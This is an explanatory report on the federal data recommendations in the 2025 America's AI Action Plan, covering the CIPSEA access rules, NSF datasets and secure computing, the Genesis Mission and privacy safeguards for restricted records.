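# Federal data for AI in America's AI Action Plan of July 2025

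## What the plan says about federal data

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), released on 23 July, is the Trump administration's program for keeping the United States ahead of other countries in artificial intelligence. Its three pillars are faster innovation at home, more infrastructure such as data centers and power plants, and a stronger American position abroad. The pillars contain 103 bulleted items under the recurring heading "Recommended Policy Actions", and eight of these are mainly about data that federal agencies hold, fund or manage. Some of the eight would create new scientific datasets, some would let approved people use confidential records, and one would get the officials in charge of data to work with the officials in charge of AI.

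### Legal standing

President Trump ordered the plan three days after taking office. Section 4 of the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) gave three presidential advisers (for science and technology, for AI and crypto, and for national security) 180 days to submit an action plan to him. The order does not require agencies to carry out the advisers' recommendations. Section 6 makes the order subject to existing law and to the money Congress has appropriated, and gives no one a right to sue over it.

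The plan appropriates no money and changes no statute. A recommendation takes effect when an agency acts on it with its existing powers and money, or when Congress provides new ones. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the plan as "enacted" on the day of its release, which could mislead readers who take the word in its usual sense. Congress has treated the plan as a set of proposals. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the briefing paper for a January 2026 hearing, lists questions for the hearing that include which recommendations matter most and how Congress could support them. The paper identifies the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as the office in charge of overseeing the plan's implementation.

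The President went further on some parts of the plan. According to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, he signed three executive orders on the day the plan was released, covering which language models agencies may buy, the export of American AI, and permits for data centers. Partnership on AI's *Understanding the US AI Action Plan* notes that the orders set targets, actors and timelines for certain aspects of the plan, while it remained unclear how agencies would implement many of the recommendations. None of the three orders is about data, so the eight data items were initially backed only by the plan and any existing statutes on the same subjects.

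### Open, restricted and AI-ready data

Those statutes matter because federal data includes both open and restricted data. Open data is government data that anyone may obtain and reuse, published in formats that software can read. One example is the Census Bureau's estimates of how many businesses use AI, from its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Restricted data is federal data that agencies cannot publish, usually because it identifies people or firms. Only approved users may work with it. The Census Bureau's identifiable business records, for example, are restricted. The bureau may share them with the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but only under a written agreement and for statistical purposes.

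AI-ready data is data that someone has described, structured and checked well enough for an AI system to be trained on it or to use it correctly. The White House uses the phrase "AI-ready" once in the plan and does not define it. Whether data is AI-ready does not depend on whether it is public or confidential. The most likely federal example is a group of 10 datasets that the National Science Foundation (NSF), citing the plan, selected for the National AI Research Resource. This pilot program gives researchers computing power and data for AI experiments.

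Whether data is ready for AI depends heavily on metadata, the description attached to a dataset. Taka Ariga of the Data Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for better use of government data, gave an example in FedScoop's *A government data policy deadline is nearing* (2026). In government files, "CDC" can stand for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or for "calculated date of confinement", a baby's due date. Without a description that shows which meaning is intended, a chatbot may pick the wrong one.

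The U.S. Congress' *Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2019), or Evidence Act, sets most of the rules for open and restricted data and is meant to make agencies base policy on data and evaluation. One part, the OPEN Government Data Act, requires agencies to publish their public data in machine-readable form under an open license, keep an inventory of the data they hold, and appoint a chief data officer. Another part, the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), protects information that people and firms give the government for statistical purposes. An official who willfully discloses it faces up to five years in prison. CIPSEA also directs agencies to make more data available, under safeguards, for building evidence.

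### The eight recommendations

The two items about researchers come from the plan's section on AI-enabled science. The next five come from its section on scientific datasets, and the last comes from its section on AI adoption in government.

| What the White House recommends | Who is to do it | Verb in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Count the impact of researchers' earlier datasets when reviewing their new grant proposals, so that they release more good data | No body named; in practice, agencies that fund research | Incentivize |
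| Make federally funded researchers disclose the non-proprietary, non-sensitive datasets that AI models use in their work | No body named; in practice, the same funding agencies | Require |
| Recommend minimum quality standards for scientific data used to train AI models | The Machine Learning and AI Subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, an interagency body | Direct |
| Issue the CIPSEA rules on access to federal data | The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issues rules and guidance to agencies | Promulgate |
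| Set up secure computing environments where approved users can apply AI to restricted data | NSF and the Department of Energy | Establish |
| Open an online portal for the National Secure Data Service, an NSF demonstration project for linking and using restricted data | NSF | Create |
| Look into a program to sequence the genomes of living things on federal lands | The National Science and Technology Council, with the Departments of Agriculture, Energy and the Interior, the National Institutes of Health, NSF and a network of research partnerships | Explore |
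| Make the Chief AI Officer Council the main venue for coordinating AI adoption, and have it work with six other councils | The Chief AI Officer Council; no body named to formalize its role | Formalize |

The verbs are a fair but imperfect first guide to how much each item demands. "Promulgate" is the strongest, mostly because Congress had already told OMB that it "shall" write these rules. OMB would still have to issue them if the White House withdrew the plan. One set would carry out the presumption of accessibility, under which agencies must let statistical agencies use their data for building evidence unless a statute forbids it. Another would expand secure access to the statistical agencies' own data. The Data Foundation (2025) welcomed the plan two days after its release and called the rules overdue.

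"Require" sounds just as firm, but the item on datasets names no agency and no penalty. A funding agency could make disclosure a condition of its grants. It is not clear what "disclose" covers, though, and a researcher who names a dataset in a footnote has arguably disclosed it without publishing the data for others to use. The plan's biosecurity section also uses "require", for a rule that federally funded institutions buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. Unlike the item on datasets, that section adds that the government should create enforcement mechanisms and not rely on voluntary attestation.

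The plan directs the National Science and Technology Council's subcommittee to make recommendations on quality standards. Some summaries suggest a stronger measure. *Trump Plan Highlights AI for Science* (Zhang, 2025), for example, reported that the plan recommends that the Council set minimum standards. Under the plan's text, another body would still have to adopt the standards, and a further step would be needed before any laboratory had to meet them.

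"Establish" and "create" at least commit the government to something an outsider can check, since a secure computing environment or a portal either exists or does not. Both cost money, however, and the plan has no budget line for either. "Explore" is the weakest commitment. The genome item recommends exploring the creation of a program, with agencies collaborating on an initiative to establish it, and a few meetings could plausibly satisfy that wording even if no genomes were sequenced.

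None of the eight items has a deadline. In an August 2025 Bloomberg Law article, two analysts at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, called the plan as a whole vague and many of its parts incomplete or unrealistic (Montgomery and Siskind 2025). Their criticism seems about half right on data. It fits the two items on researchers, where the reader has to guess who will act, but it fits the OMB rules poorly because Congress had already specified who must write them and much of what they must contain.

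### The reason given, and its limits

The White House justifies these measures in two sentences. The plan says that high-quality data has become "a national strategic asset" and that other countries, including adversaries, have moved faster in amassing scientific data. It concludes that the United States must lead in creating the world's largest and best AI-ready scientific datasets. The plan names none of those other countries here and gives no figures, and the section's only footnote cites CIPSEA. The claim that other countries have moved faster may well be true, but readers cannot check it from the document.

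It also fits some of the recommendations better than others. Quality standards, genome sequencing and rewards for researchers who publish their data would all add to the stock of scientific data. The OMB rules have a different purpose. Much of the data they govern describes people and businesses, and the White House says the rules will help statistical agencies make better use of AI when they build evidence. That is a good reason to issue them, but it has little to do with a race to collect more laboratory data than a rival. The text does not support the idea that the administration meant to turn confidential records into training material, though readers could easily get that impression because the rules and the scientific recommendations share the heading "Build World-Class Scientific Datasets".

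The plan also sets limits on the use of federal data. It calls for datasets that respect individual rights and protect civil liberties, privacy and confidentiality. The disclosure item excludes proprietary and sensitive data. The items on secure computing and the portal provide for "controlled access" to restricted data, and the item on OMB's rules includes protecting confidential data from inappropriate access and use. These commitments are general, and the plan adds no new safeguard to back them, so tax and health records still rely on the laws that protected them before July 2025.

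### What the plan leaves out

Nowhere in the plan is there a general order to release federal data for training AI. The remaining passages that mention data are narrower:

- Companies and researchers testing AI tools in regulatory "sandboxes" would commit to sharing their data and results openly.
- Technology companies would give researchers more access to private computing, models and data through the National AI Research Resource.
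- The Census Bureau, the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Bureau of Labor Statistics would study AI's effect on jobs with data they already collect.
- Suppliers of synthetic DNA would share information to catch fraudulent or malicious customers.

Only the item on jobs concerns data that agencies already hold, and there the agencies would analyze it themselves.

Open data is the larger gap. The plan does not mention the OPEN Government Data Act, data inventories or metadata. The Data Foundation described the plan as building on the act's requirements for machine-readable data, but this was an advocate's reading of how the two could fit together. The requirements come from Congress and from OMB guidance issued in the last days of the Biden administration, so they apply regardless of the plan. FedScoop reported that the guidance gave agencies until 30 September 2026 to publish full inventories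 of their data.

Chief data officers, who manage agency data under the Evidence Act, are nearly absent too. The plan mentions their interagency council, the CDO Council, once, in a list of six bodies with which the Chief AI Officer Council is to coordinate. It gives the CDO Council no task of its own. In the same statement, Nick Hart, the Data Foundation's president, expressed hope that the plan "can build on" empowering chief data officers to work with the new chief AI officers.

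Later initiatives addressed part of what the plan left out. In November 2025 the President issued a separate order launching the Genesis Mission, a project to build a research platform on government scientific data. In March 2026 the administration asked Congress to expand AI-ready data as part of a proposed national policy framework.

### How much of the plan agencies have carried out

The fullest public count is the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by a Washington research institute of all 103 recommendations as of 27 August 2026. (News coverage such as GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* puts the total at "more than 90"; 103 is the number of bullets in the text.)

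| Status on 27 August 2026 | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Completed | 7 |
| Partly implemented | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |

"Completed" here means only that the administration has produced a public administrative output, such as a guidance document, a request for information or a new purchasing arrangement, not that the output has done any good. The Wilson Center gives government purchasing of AI as an example. The General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, now offers the kind of procurement toolbox the plan called for, but federal auditors found that four agencies, including the General Services Administration, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases.

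Nearly a third of the plan is classed as "not publicly verifiable," which means that the public record does not show whether anyone has acted. Some of that work may be under way.

The totals cover everything from power lines to export controls, so they can't be used to work out how the data items have fared. They do show that the standard for completion is low. By that standard, OMB could complete its item on the day it published the CIPSEA rules, before any statistical agency had obtained a new dataset under them.

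## Scientific datasets for training AI models

Four of the plan's eight data recommendations concern scientific data: quality standards, credit for researchers who share datasets, disclosure of the data that AI models use, and genome sequencing on federal lands. Most of the government's visible work on scientific data since July 2025 falls outside those four recommendations. NSF opened a program for large data systems within days of the plan's release, and in November 2025 the President launched the Genesis Mission, which has since grown to include more than 15 agencies.

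### What a model needs from a dataset

NSF chose 10 datasets for its AI research resource, including the Cell Painting Gallery, a collection of microscope images from the Broad Institute, a biomedical research center in Massachusetts. Laboratories treat cells with a drug or alter one of their genes, stain the cells with fluorescent dyes and photograph them. A model trained on enough of these images could predict how an untested drug would affect a cell.

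To learn that, the model needs the name of the drug and the dose for each image, with all doses in the same unit. If one laboratory records micromoles and another nanomoles, and nobody converts them, the same number will represent doses that differ by a factor of a thousand. The files also need a consistent format. If one laboratory stores the signal from the dye that marks the nucleus in the first channel and another stores it in the third, the model will mix up parts of the cell.

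Records of the data's origin and measurements of its error are harder to supply. Cells photographed on different days or in different trays look slightly different for reasons unrelated to the drug. If one laboratory tested most of the toxic compounds, a model could score well by recognizing images from that laboratory's microscope, but fail on images from anywhere else. Researchers can catch this only if the files record the place, time and equipment used for each image. They also need untreated cells in each tray to measure how much the images vary without the drug.

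*Data's Role in Unlocking Scientific Potential* (2024), by SCSP, a Washington research group on technology competition, argues that journal articles necessarily leave out some experimental data and many details, which makes the articles hard for other scientists to build on.

Documenting a dataset fully takes time, and Dana Grisham (2026), who co-leads the Genesis Mission's data team, has described a compromise with three levels of metadata. A catalog entry holds standard fields that software can search. A data card adds the background, file structure, methods and terms of reuse. A datasheet, the fullest document, covers limitations, intended uses and the unwritten knowledge of the people who made the data. The team wants people to write the datasheets, perhaps from an automated draft, and reserves them for "published, elite datasets". For images like those in the Cell Painting Gallery, the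 catalog entry would help a researcher find the files, but a warning about microscopes would probably appear only in the datasheet.

### Minimum quality standards

According to ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025), the recommendations from the National Science and Technology Council's AI subcommittee would cover biological, chemical, physical, materials science and other data. Funding agencies could then make the recommendations a condition of grants, or research data repositories could refuse files that don't meet them.

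One minimum standard may not serve every field. Error in a telescope reading has little in common with error in a cell image, so a universal standard might have to cover only basics such as units, origin and license. Darío Gil, the Energy Department under secretary who directs the Genesis Mission, seems to favor a slower, field-specific approach. The American Institute of Physics reported that Gil told a hearing the mission would have to curate AI-ready datasets "discipline by discipline and field by field".

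The subcommittee does not appear to have published any recommendations by December 2026, although it could be drafting them privately. Grisham's team has gone ahead with minimum metadata standards for Genesis. These standards are at best a partial substitute for the recommendations, because a laboratory can fully describe a dataset that measures the wrong thing.

### Credit and disclosure for researchers

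Scientists build careers mostly on papers, so they gain little from spending months cleaning data for others to use. The plan addresses this by having reviewers of new grant proposals consider the impact of datasets from the applicant's earlier funded work. Funding agencies would have to change their review criteria and tell reviewers what counts as impact. Download counts are easy to collect but favor fields with many researchers, and young researchers with no earlier grant would have no such dataset to cite. A sensible version would probably give credit for a good dataset without penalizing applicants who lack one.

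To apply the disclosure rule, an agency could ask grant holders to list in each progress report the datasets their AI models used. This is simple enough for a chemist who trains a small model on known measurements, but much harder for one who uses a commercial chatbot, since its developer may not have published its training data. The rule could reasonably cover only the data the researcher supplied. Someone would also have to decide which datasets are exempt as proprietary or sensitive, and if researchers decide for themselves, agencies will find it hard to check their decisions.

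Neither measure appears in NSF's July 2025 announcement of its data programs or in the order that launched Genesis, though an agency may have changed its own grant rules with less publicity. Energy Department leadership has shown some sympathy for the idea. McKenzie (2025), in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*, quoted an article in which Gil and the Stanford physicist Kathryn Moler argued that scientists who use AI must open their data, methods, code and outputs to public scrutiny. Their opinion article goes further than the plan's wording but does not bind grant holders.

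### Genomes from federal lands

A sequencing program would send biologists to collect samples of plants, animals and microbes from parks, forests and other federal land. Laboratories would read each organism's full DNA and store the sequence with the species and the place and date of collection. The White House wants the data for training biological foundation models, which are general models that researchers adapt to particular tasks. The samples would make the training data more varied, because scientists have sequenced most wild species much less than people, crops and laboratory animals.

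The National Science and Technology Council would have to bring together the departments that manage the land and the agencies that can pay for sequencing. In a possible sign of progress, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) includes a research challenge under which the Department of the Interior will integrate data it already collects on minerals, water, underground energy and biological systems, partly to improve understanding of public lands. The announcement does not mention genome sequencing, and integrating existing records, though useful, would not produce the new sequences envisioned in the plan.

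### NSF's data systems and ten datasets

NSF made the quickest visible response to the plan. It launched the Integrated Data Systems and Services program and, on the same day, named the 10 datasets for its National AI Research Resource pilot. According to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Integrated Data Systems Services Program*, this happened on a Thursday in July, so at most eight days after the plan's release. NSF had already run a competition for the datasets with a working group from 12 federal agencies. The competition must have started well before July, so the plan contributed little to the result.

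Before this program, NSF had none dedicated to supporting the day-to-day operation of national-scale data systems. The new program will pay for such systems, for the expansion of successful prototypes and regional systems, and for planning grants to develop ideas that are not yet ready to build. NSF intends the systems to connect data with computing, instruments and software, so that a researcher in one state can find a dataset held in another and train a model on it. The program funds infrastructure and services more than new measurements.

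The 10 datasets are an odd assortment, including data for finding shipwrecks, simulations of turbulent fluids, pictures of ocean life, fixes for software security flaws and bacterial data related to premature birth. All come from universities, research institutes or nonprofits. The range is wide because NSF asked for submissions that would help people learn AI skills. The selection gives existing data more users and better connections to computing, but it adds little to the country's stock of scientific data and falls far short of the plan's goal of the world's largest and best datasets.

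### The Genesis Mission

The White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025), signed on 24 November, launched the Genesis Mission to use federal scientific data to train AI models and build AI agents that test hypotheses. The order calls this data the world's largest such collection. It cites the AI Action Plan, and McKenzie described the mission as a significant expansion of the plan's ideas on datasets. The Secretary of Energy carries out the mission within the Department of Energy, and the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, coordinates the other agencies.

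The central component, the American Science and Security Platform, is meant to connect the department's supercomputers, AI models, datasets and robotic laboratories. A scientist would sign in once, choose a model, find relevant data, and have AI agents run simulations or propose experiments. In the design that Grisham presented, each laboratory keeps and maintains its own datasets and decides who may use them. It registers them with the platform through a common gateway and accepts a "data contract" that sets the requirements for participation.

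AIP reported that researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York had used 300 petabytes of data from a particle collider in a study of a model for nuclear and particle physics. Another laboratory, Fermilab, stores datasets from Genesis projects and provides them for training models.

#### The 120-day data deadline

By 24 March 2026, the Secretary of Energy had to identify an initial set of data and model assets, including their metadata and how their origin is tracked. The Secretary also had to develop a plan for adding datasets from other agencies, universities, companies and federally funded research. The order does not require the department to publish either, and it is unclear whether the department met the deadline.

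The Department of Energy's *ModCon Confab26* (2026), which summarizes a series of hackathons for teams building Genesis models, provides better evidence of how usable the data was. An early hackathon revealed problems with logging in and with the data catalog. On 18 February, 10 or 11 teams tested every step from finding data to registering a finished model, and in April more than 180 people took part in a larger trial. The department was clearly running datasets through the system around the time of the deadline. But in May, Grisham still listed modernizing "large troves" of department data among the mission's major challenges.

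#### The 270-day demonstration

The order required the Secretary only to "seek to demonstrate" an initial operating capability on at least one national challenge by 21 August 2026, its best-known deadline, and only if Congress had provided the money.

Officials pointed to two demonstrations before that date. In June the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that maintains nuclear weapons, announced a test vehicle called Aires Tide. Scientists had designed it with AI and two supercomputers, printed parts of it, and dropped it from 32,000 feet over Utah. NNSA (2026) called this the "first tangible demonstration of the platform" and put the cost at one-fifteenth that of traditional manufacturing. The announcement does not mention shared scientific datasets, so it offers little evidence that the data side of the platform worked.

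The department demonstrated the platform on 22 July at a conference in Washington. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reported that the demonstration was a recorded video, which disappointed some of the audience. The video showed a single login for all partner institutions and access to AI models, along with agents and datasets from the national laboratories. The department also announced 278 research awards that day, and the winning teams were to receive access to the platform.

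On a lenient reading, the Department of Energy met the deadline a month early. A stricter reading would require evidence that outside scientists were doing real work on the platform by 21 August, which a recorded video does not provide. The department's web page *The Genesis Mission* (2025), updated in September 2026, still stated that the mission "is building" the platform.

#### Who can use the data

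The Genesis platform will hold proprietary and federally curated datasets as well as some open ones, and the order makes access subject to classification, privacy and intellectual property law. The Department of Energy must vet users and collaborators to "the highest standards". It must also set uniform rules on data access and cybersecurity for partners outside government, and write policies on who owns and may sell what those partners discover. None of these duties has a deadline. Award winners apply for access through the department's *Request Resources* page.

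Grisham's list of unsolved problems suggests that the rules lagged behind the technology in May 2026. The list included data-use agreements, security standards and whether an AI agent should have the same access as a person. It also included the "mosaic effect", in which individually harmless datasets reveal something sensitive when combined. Agents make this worse because they can search and combine far more datasets than a person could.

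These questions became more pressing in July, when the White House extended the mission to other agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs is to use Energy Department supercomputers and the health records and genetic data from its Million Veteran Program to train models that detect disease earlier. The 2025 plan contained no such project. The project may well save lives, and existing privacy law still applies, but it brings restricted data about people into a program that began with laboratory measurements.

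#### Money

The order committed no funding, but by July the White House counted more than $5 billion in federal commitments, and by October the department had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026). In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), Gil said that more than 5,000 proposals had come in and called for more research money and a law to make the mission permanent.

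Data preparation is part of the work still waiting for that money. Gil said in November that making existing datasets AI-ready still required "a huge amount of effort" (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). The source of the money is contentious, and Gil has rejected reports that the under secretary's office is diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

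### The March 2026 request to Congress

The White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026), a set of legislative proposals, contains a single sentence on federal data. It proposes that Congress fund putting federal datasets into AI-ready form so that companies and universities can train AI on them.

The new request goes well beyond the 2025 plan, which concentrated on scientific data and never proposed a general release for training. It covers "federal datasets" without limiting them to science, so it could include patent files or crop reports, and it names companies among the recipients. Spending public money this way is reasonable in one respect, because no single company has much reason to clean up a dataset that its competitors can use too. But taxpayers would be paying to prepare training material for some very rich firms, an objection the White House does not address. It also gives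 no budget, list of datasets or lead agency. The sentence does not mention confidential records, although the laws that protect them would still apply unless Congress changed them.

By late November, Congress had provided no new money for Genesis, the most obvious vehicle for part of this request. According to Wilkinson, both chambers rejected the White House's proposed $1.2 billion budget for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. The Senate Appropriations Committee instead drafted a ceiling of about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. Neither figure is specifically for data. Congress had not passed the fiscal 2027 spending bill, and the department was running on the previous year's funding under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December. It is less clear whether any separate bill takes up the wider request for datasets outside science.

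### Is data governance an afterthought?

In *National AI Ambitions Need a Data Governance Backbone. RDaF Can Provide It*, Campo and Marcum (2025) complained that many ways of carrying out the plan treated data governance as an afterthought. By data governance they mean the rules for collecting, describing, sharing, reusing and auditing data. They argued that without such rules, the government would repeat familiar failures on a larger scale, including results nobody can reproduce and models whose training data nobody can trace.

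Campo and Marcum proposed using the Research Data Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The framework divides a dataset's life into stages, from planning and creation through sharing to preservation or disposal, and helps organizations decide who is responsible for each. A laboratory using it for cell images, for example, would decide before the experiment who records the microscope settings, and would later log who used the files. Campo and Marcum stress that agencies could start immediately, without a new law, through guidance, grant conditions and training.

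The criticism seems fair, since the plan covers acquiring data at length and looking after it only briefly. It is a little hard on the quality standards, which are a governance measure even if nobody has published them. It also came two months before the Genesis order, which calls for metadata, tracking of origin and access rules. Governance was therefore part of that program from the start, though it remained unfinished in 2026.

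The Data Foundation, where Marcum is a senior fellow, had been more positive in July 2025. Its president praised the plan's commitment to privacy alongside better datasets as a transparent and accountable approach. Marcum and Campo were giving their own views, not the foundation's. The two positions are closer than they seem, since the president addressed what the plan promises, while Marcum and Campo addressed how agencies would carry it out.

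The framework's main weakness is that it's voluntary, so a busy agency can ignore it. Campo and Marcum consider the voluntary approach an advantage, and it does make adoption easier. The framework can help a laboratory decide who should record the error in its measurements, but it doesn't specify how much error is too much for training a model, so the subcommittee would still have to write its standards.

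## Secure access to restricted federal data

Three of the plan's eight data recommendations concern restricted data: the CIPSEA rules, the secure computing environments and the portal for the National Secure Data Service. By early December 2026, OMB did not appear to have proposed either of the two required rules. Researchers were using an NSF computing environment, though work on it had begun a year before the plan, and the portal did not seem to have opened.

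### The presumption of accessibility

Congress put the presumption in Section 3581 of Title 44 of the U.S. Code. When a statistical agency asks another agency for a dataset to build evidence, the head of the other agency must provide it "to the extent practicable". That phrase leaves some room to refuse, for instance if extracting the records from an old computer system would cost more than the study is worth. Only statistical agencies or units recognized by OMB can invoke the presumption.

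The presumption in favor of sharing has two exceptions. One covers data under a statute that bars the sharing, or the intended use, and leaves the agency no discretion. The other covers laws passed after 14 January 2019, which are supposed to cite the provision explicitly if Congress wants an exemption. A law passed by that date under which an agency "shall not disclose" wage records to anyone would therefore exempt them. A law under which the agency "may" share them would not, because it leaves the agency a choice, which the presumption settles in favor of sharing.

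Many statutes are hard to interpret. *Presumption of Data Access for Statistical Agencies and Units*, a 2024 presentation by Rother, an OMB official, quotes a House report which found that agencies may interpret the same law differently, and that there was no consensus on how, when and with whom they could share data. Congress therefore told OMB to write rules that include a list of the exempting statutes. The rules must also require agencies to provide data promptly, and set a transparent process for requests and replies and standards for complying with the Privacy Act of 1974, which governs federal records about individuals. The list is probably the most useful part, since it would replace many separate legal opinions with one.

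The presumption doesn't override contracts. If an agency bought data from a company under a license that forbids sharing, the license still holds.

### Data that statistical agencies already hold

Section 3582 covers the next step, giving people outside the statistical agencies access to the confidential data those agencies hold. Each agency must expand access to its data while protecting it from inappropriate use, and OMB must write the rules for doing so.

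Those rules have to set common sensitivity levels, each with a matching level of access. A payroll file with names and exact salaries might be at the top level, open only to approved researchers in a secure environment. The agency would then consider whether it could make a less sensitive version that more people could use, perhaps with no names and with ages in ten-year bands. Before releasing any version to the public, it would have to conduct a comprehensive risk assessment and post the result in the federal data catalog.

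A third provision, Section 3583, requires a single application process for all the statistical agencies, so researchers no longer have to learn a different procedure for each.

### Why OMB still owes two rules

Congress passed all this in the Evidence Act, which became law in January 2019. When the plan came out six and a half years later, OMB had finished two of the four main pieces. It set up the common application process through a policy memorandum in December 2022. It proposed a rule on the statistical agencies' basic duties in August 2023 and issued the final version, known as the Trust Regulation, in October 2024.

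According to the Office of Management and Budget, the Trust Regulation covers four duties of statistical agencies: producing relevant and timely statistics, making them credible and accurate, staying objective, and keeping people's answers confidential and using them only for statistics. Other federal agencies must support them in these duties. Issuing this regulation first made some sense, because a benefits agency will be more willing to hand over its records if binding rules limit what the recipient can do with them.

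That left the presumption rule and the secure-access rule. The reasons for the delay are not entirely clear, but understaffing is a likely one. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) described the chief statistician's office at OMB, which handles these rules, as lacking the staff and money to lead the statistical system. The chief statistician's post has also changed hands often. FedScoop reported that Stuart Levenbach, who had taken over by January 2026, was the third person to hold it under Trump.

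The same American Statistical Association report found that OMB had released no draft of the data-sharing rule as of December 2025. The government's *Executive Order Review Search Results*, a list of rules awaiting White House review, had 173 entries in late October 2026. Only one came from OMB, and it was about drones. There is no public sign that OMB has proposed or issued either rule, though it could be working on drafts privately, and a rule that it doesn't consider "significant" would skip White House review.

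OMB has to publish a proposal, take comments and revise the text, which took about 14 months for the Trust Regulation. At that pace, even a rule proposed as early as December 2026 would not become final until early 2028.

The duty to share has been in force since July 2019, even without the rules. But the American Statistical Association found that agencies routinely spend months or years negotiating each data-sharing agreement.

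### Three requests for the same payroll records

Suppose a benefits agency holds payroll records showing each worker's name, employer and quarterly pay. The governing statute lets the agency decide when to share them. A statistical agency, a university researcher and an AI company each ask for a copy.

The statistical agency, which wants to find out whether pay is falling in occupations that use AI heavily, has the strongest claim. The statute leaves the benefits agency discretion, so the presumption applies and that agency must provide the records if practicable. The plan adds only a call for OMB to finish the rules. Until OMB does, the statistical agency has no deadline to cite and no official list to settle legal disputes. If the statute banned disclosure outright, the request would fail, and OMB's rules could not change that.

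The university researcher wants to study the same question for a journal article. The presumption does not entitle the researcher to data from the benefits agency. The researcher could seek access under Section 3583, but only to data that a statistical agency has already acquired, and so would have to wait until the first request succeeded and the records appeared in the catalog.

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counted 1,564 confidential datasets in the catalog and 317 applications during the year. Applications to a single agency took an average of 53 days, against a limit of 84, and those involving several agencies took an average of 129 days, against a limit of 168. One application from September 2025, listed in the Standard Application Process Portal, requested access to two surveys of people with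 degrees for 60 months through a secure facility. After approval, the center collects separate security paperwork, as the Federal Register's *Data Security Requirements for Accessing Confidential Data* (2026) explains.

The process moved to a new government website in June 2026. Garnier (2026), in the Data Foundation article *One Front Door, Years in the Making*, took this as evidence that a single point of access to confidential statistics is now permanent public infrastructure. That seems a little optimistic, because in 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics and three other statistical agencies paused their reviews or postponed their application windows, and applicants who needed their data had to wait.

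The AI company wants to train a chatbot that gives salary advice to paying customers. It cannot use the presumption. The application process is open to "other individuals, as appropriate", but only for developing evidence, and a commercial chatbot is not evidence in that sense. The plan calls for "controlled access" to restricted data without defining who should get it, and it cannot override the statute. The company could use published wage statistics. Its economists might well qualify for access if they wanted to write a study of wages, since eligibility depends on the purpose of the work, but they could not then put the records into the chatbot.

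### How a secure computing environment works

A secure computing environment lets researchers analyze restricted data without receiving a copy. An agency first approves the project and the people who will work on it. The approved researchers then log in to a remote system that holds the records and the software to analyze them. They can run calculations, but they can't download the records or paste them into an email.

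When researchers want to take a result out, a reviewer checks it. Suppose a table gives average pay by occupation and county, and one figure is based on two crane operators. Either of them could work out the other's pay from the average, so the reviewer would remove that figure or merge the county with its neighbors.

NSF's version is the Secure Compute Environment. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, received the $8,968,677 contract in July 2024, according to America's DataHub Consortium's *Secure Compute Environment Testbed for a National Secure Data Service*. The consortium is a public-private partnership that runs projects for the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, the NSF statistical agency in charge of the National Secure Data Service.

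Building it took longer than the consortium first planned. America's DataHub Consortium's *ADC SCET Webinar* (2024) allowed about five months for construction and testing, and then a demonstration with an estimated 500 users through August 2026. The later schedule had the test version ready in summer 2025, a year after the award. In its list of lessons learned, NORC attributes the delay to a late contract and a tight timetable for security approval. NORC also describes moving users from the test version to a production version, with training materials and a single login.

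Legal permission was the harder problem. NORC had approval to store restricted data, but each agency has its own restrictions on moving records in, and NORC called working through them "a complicated and lengthy process". The rules OMB has not issued would not remove all of these restrictions, but common standards would probably shorten the process.

### Taking a trained model out

Reviewing outputs works well for tables, but a model is much harder to check. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the model, and some of them can store individual records. A reviewer can't find a crane operator's salary by reading those numbers, but someone who has the model might recover it by asking for the most likely pay of a 58-year-old crane operator in a small county.

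One solution is to keep the model inside the secure environment and release only reviewed answers. This is safe, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to share the model. Another is to try to extract training records from the model before releasing it, which can reveal a leak but can't prove there isn't one. A third, differential privacy, adds random noise during training so that no single person's record can affect the result very much. This sets a mathematical limit on what leaks, but it usually makes the model less accurate, and the loss of accuracy tends to be largest for small groups.

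The third approach may have become harder to use at two of the main statistical agencies. *2026 Midyear Update* (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department issued an order in early June barring the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding noise to protect confidentiality, though they may still make data coarser or withhold it. The order concerns statistical products, and it is unclear whether a trained model counts as one. If it does, the two agencies have lost the best-understood protection for models just as the White House wants more AI work on restricted data.

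The plan does not discuss what may leave a secure environment. Its operator will have to decide, and it would be sensible to start by letting out small models trained on less sensitive data.

### The National Secure Data Service

The National Secure Data Service predates the plan. Madray (2024) explained in *Towards a National Secure Data Service* that Section 10375 of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 calls for a five-year demonstration project to test how a full service should work. The aim is a set of shared tools for finding, linking and using government data across agencies. The service is meant to complement the agencies' own secure facilities and the federal network of research data centers.

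Public funding figures are incomplete. The National Science Foundation has announced awards of more than $10 million for pilot projects, which may overlap with the NORC contract. Pierson and colleagues found that the service's parent, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, was the only main statistical agency whose program budget gained purchasing power over the long run, most recently because of the service.

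#### Pilots and results

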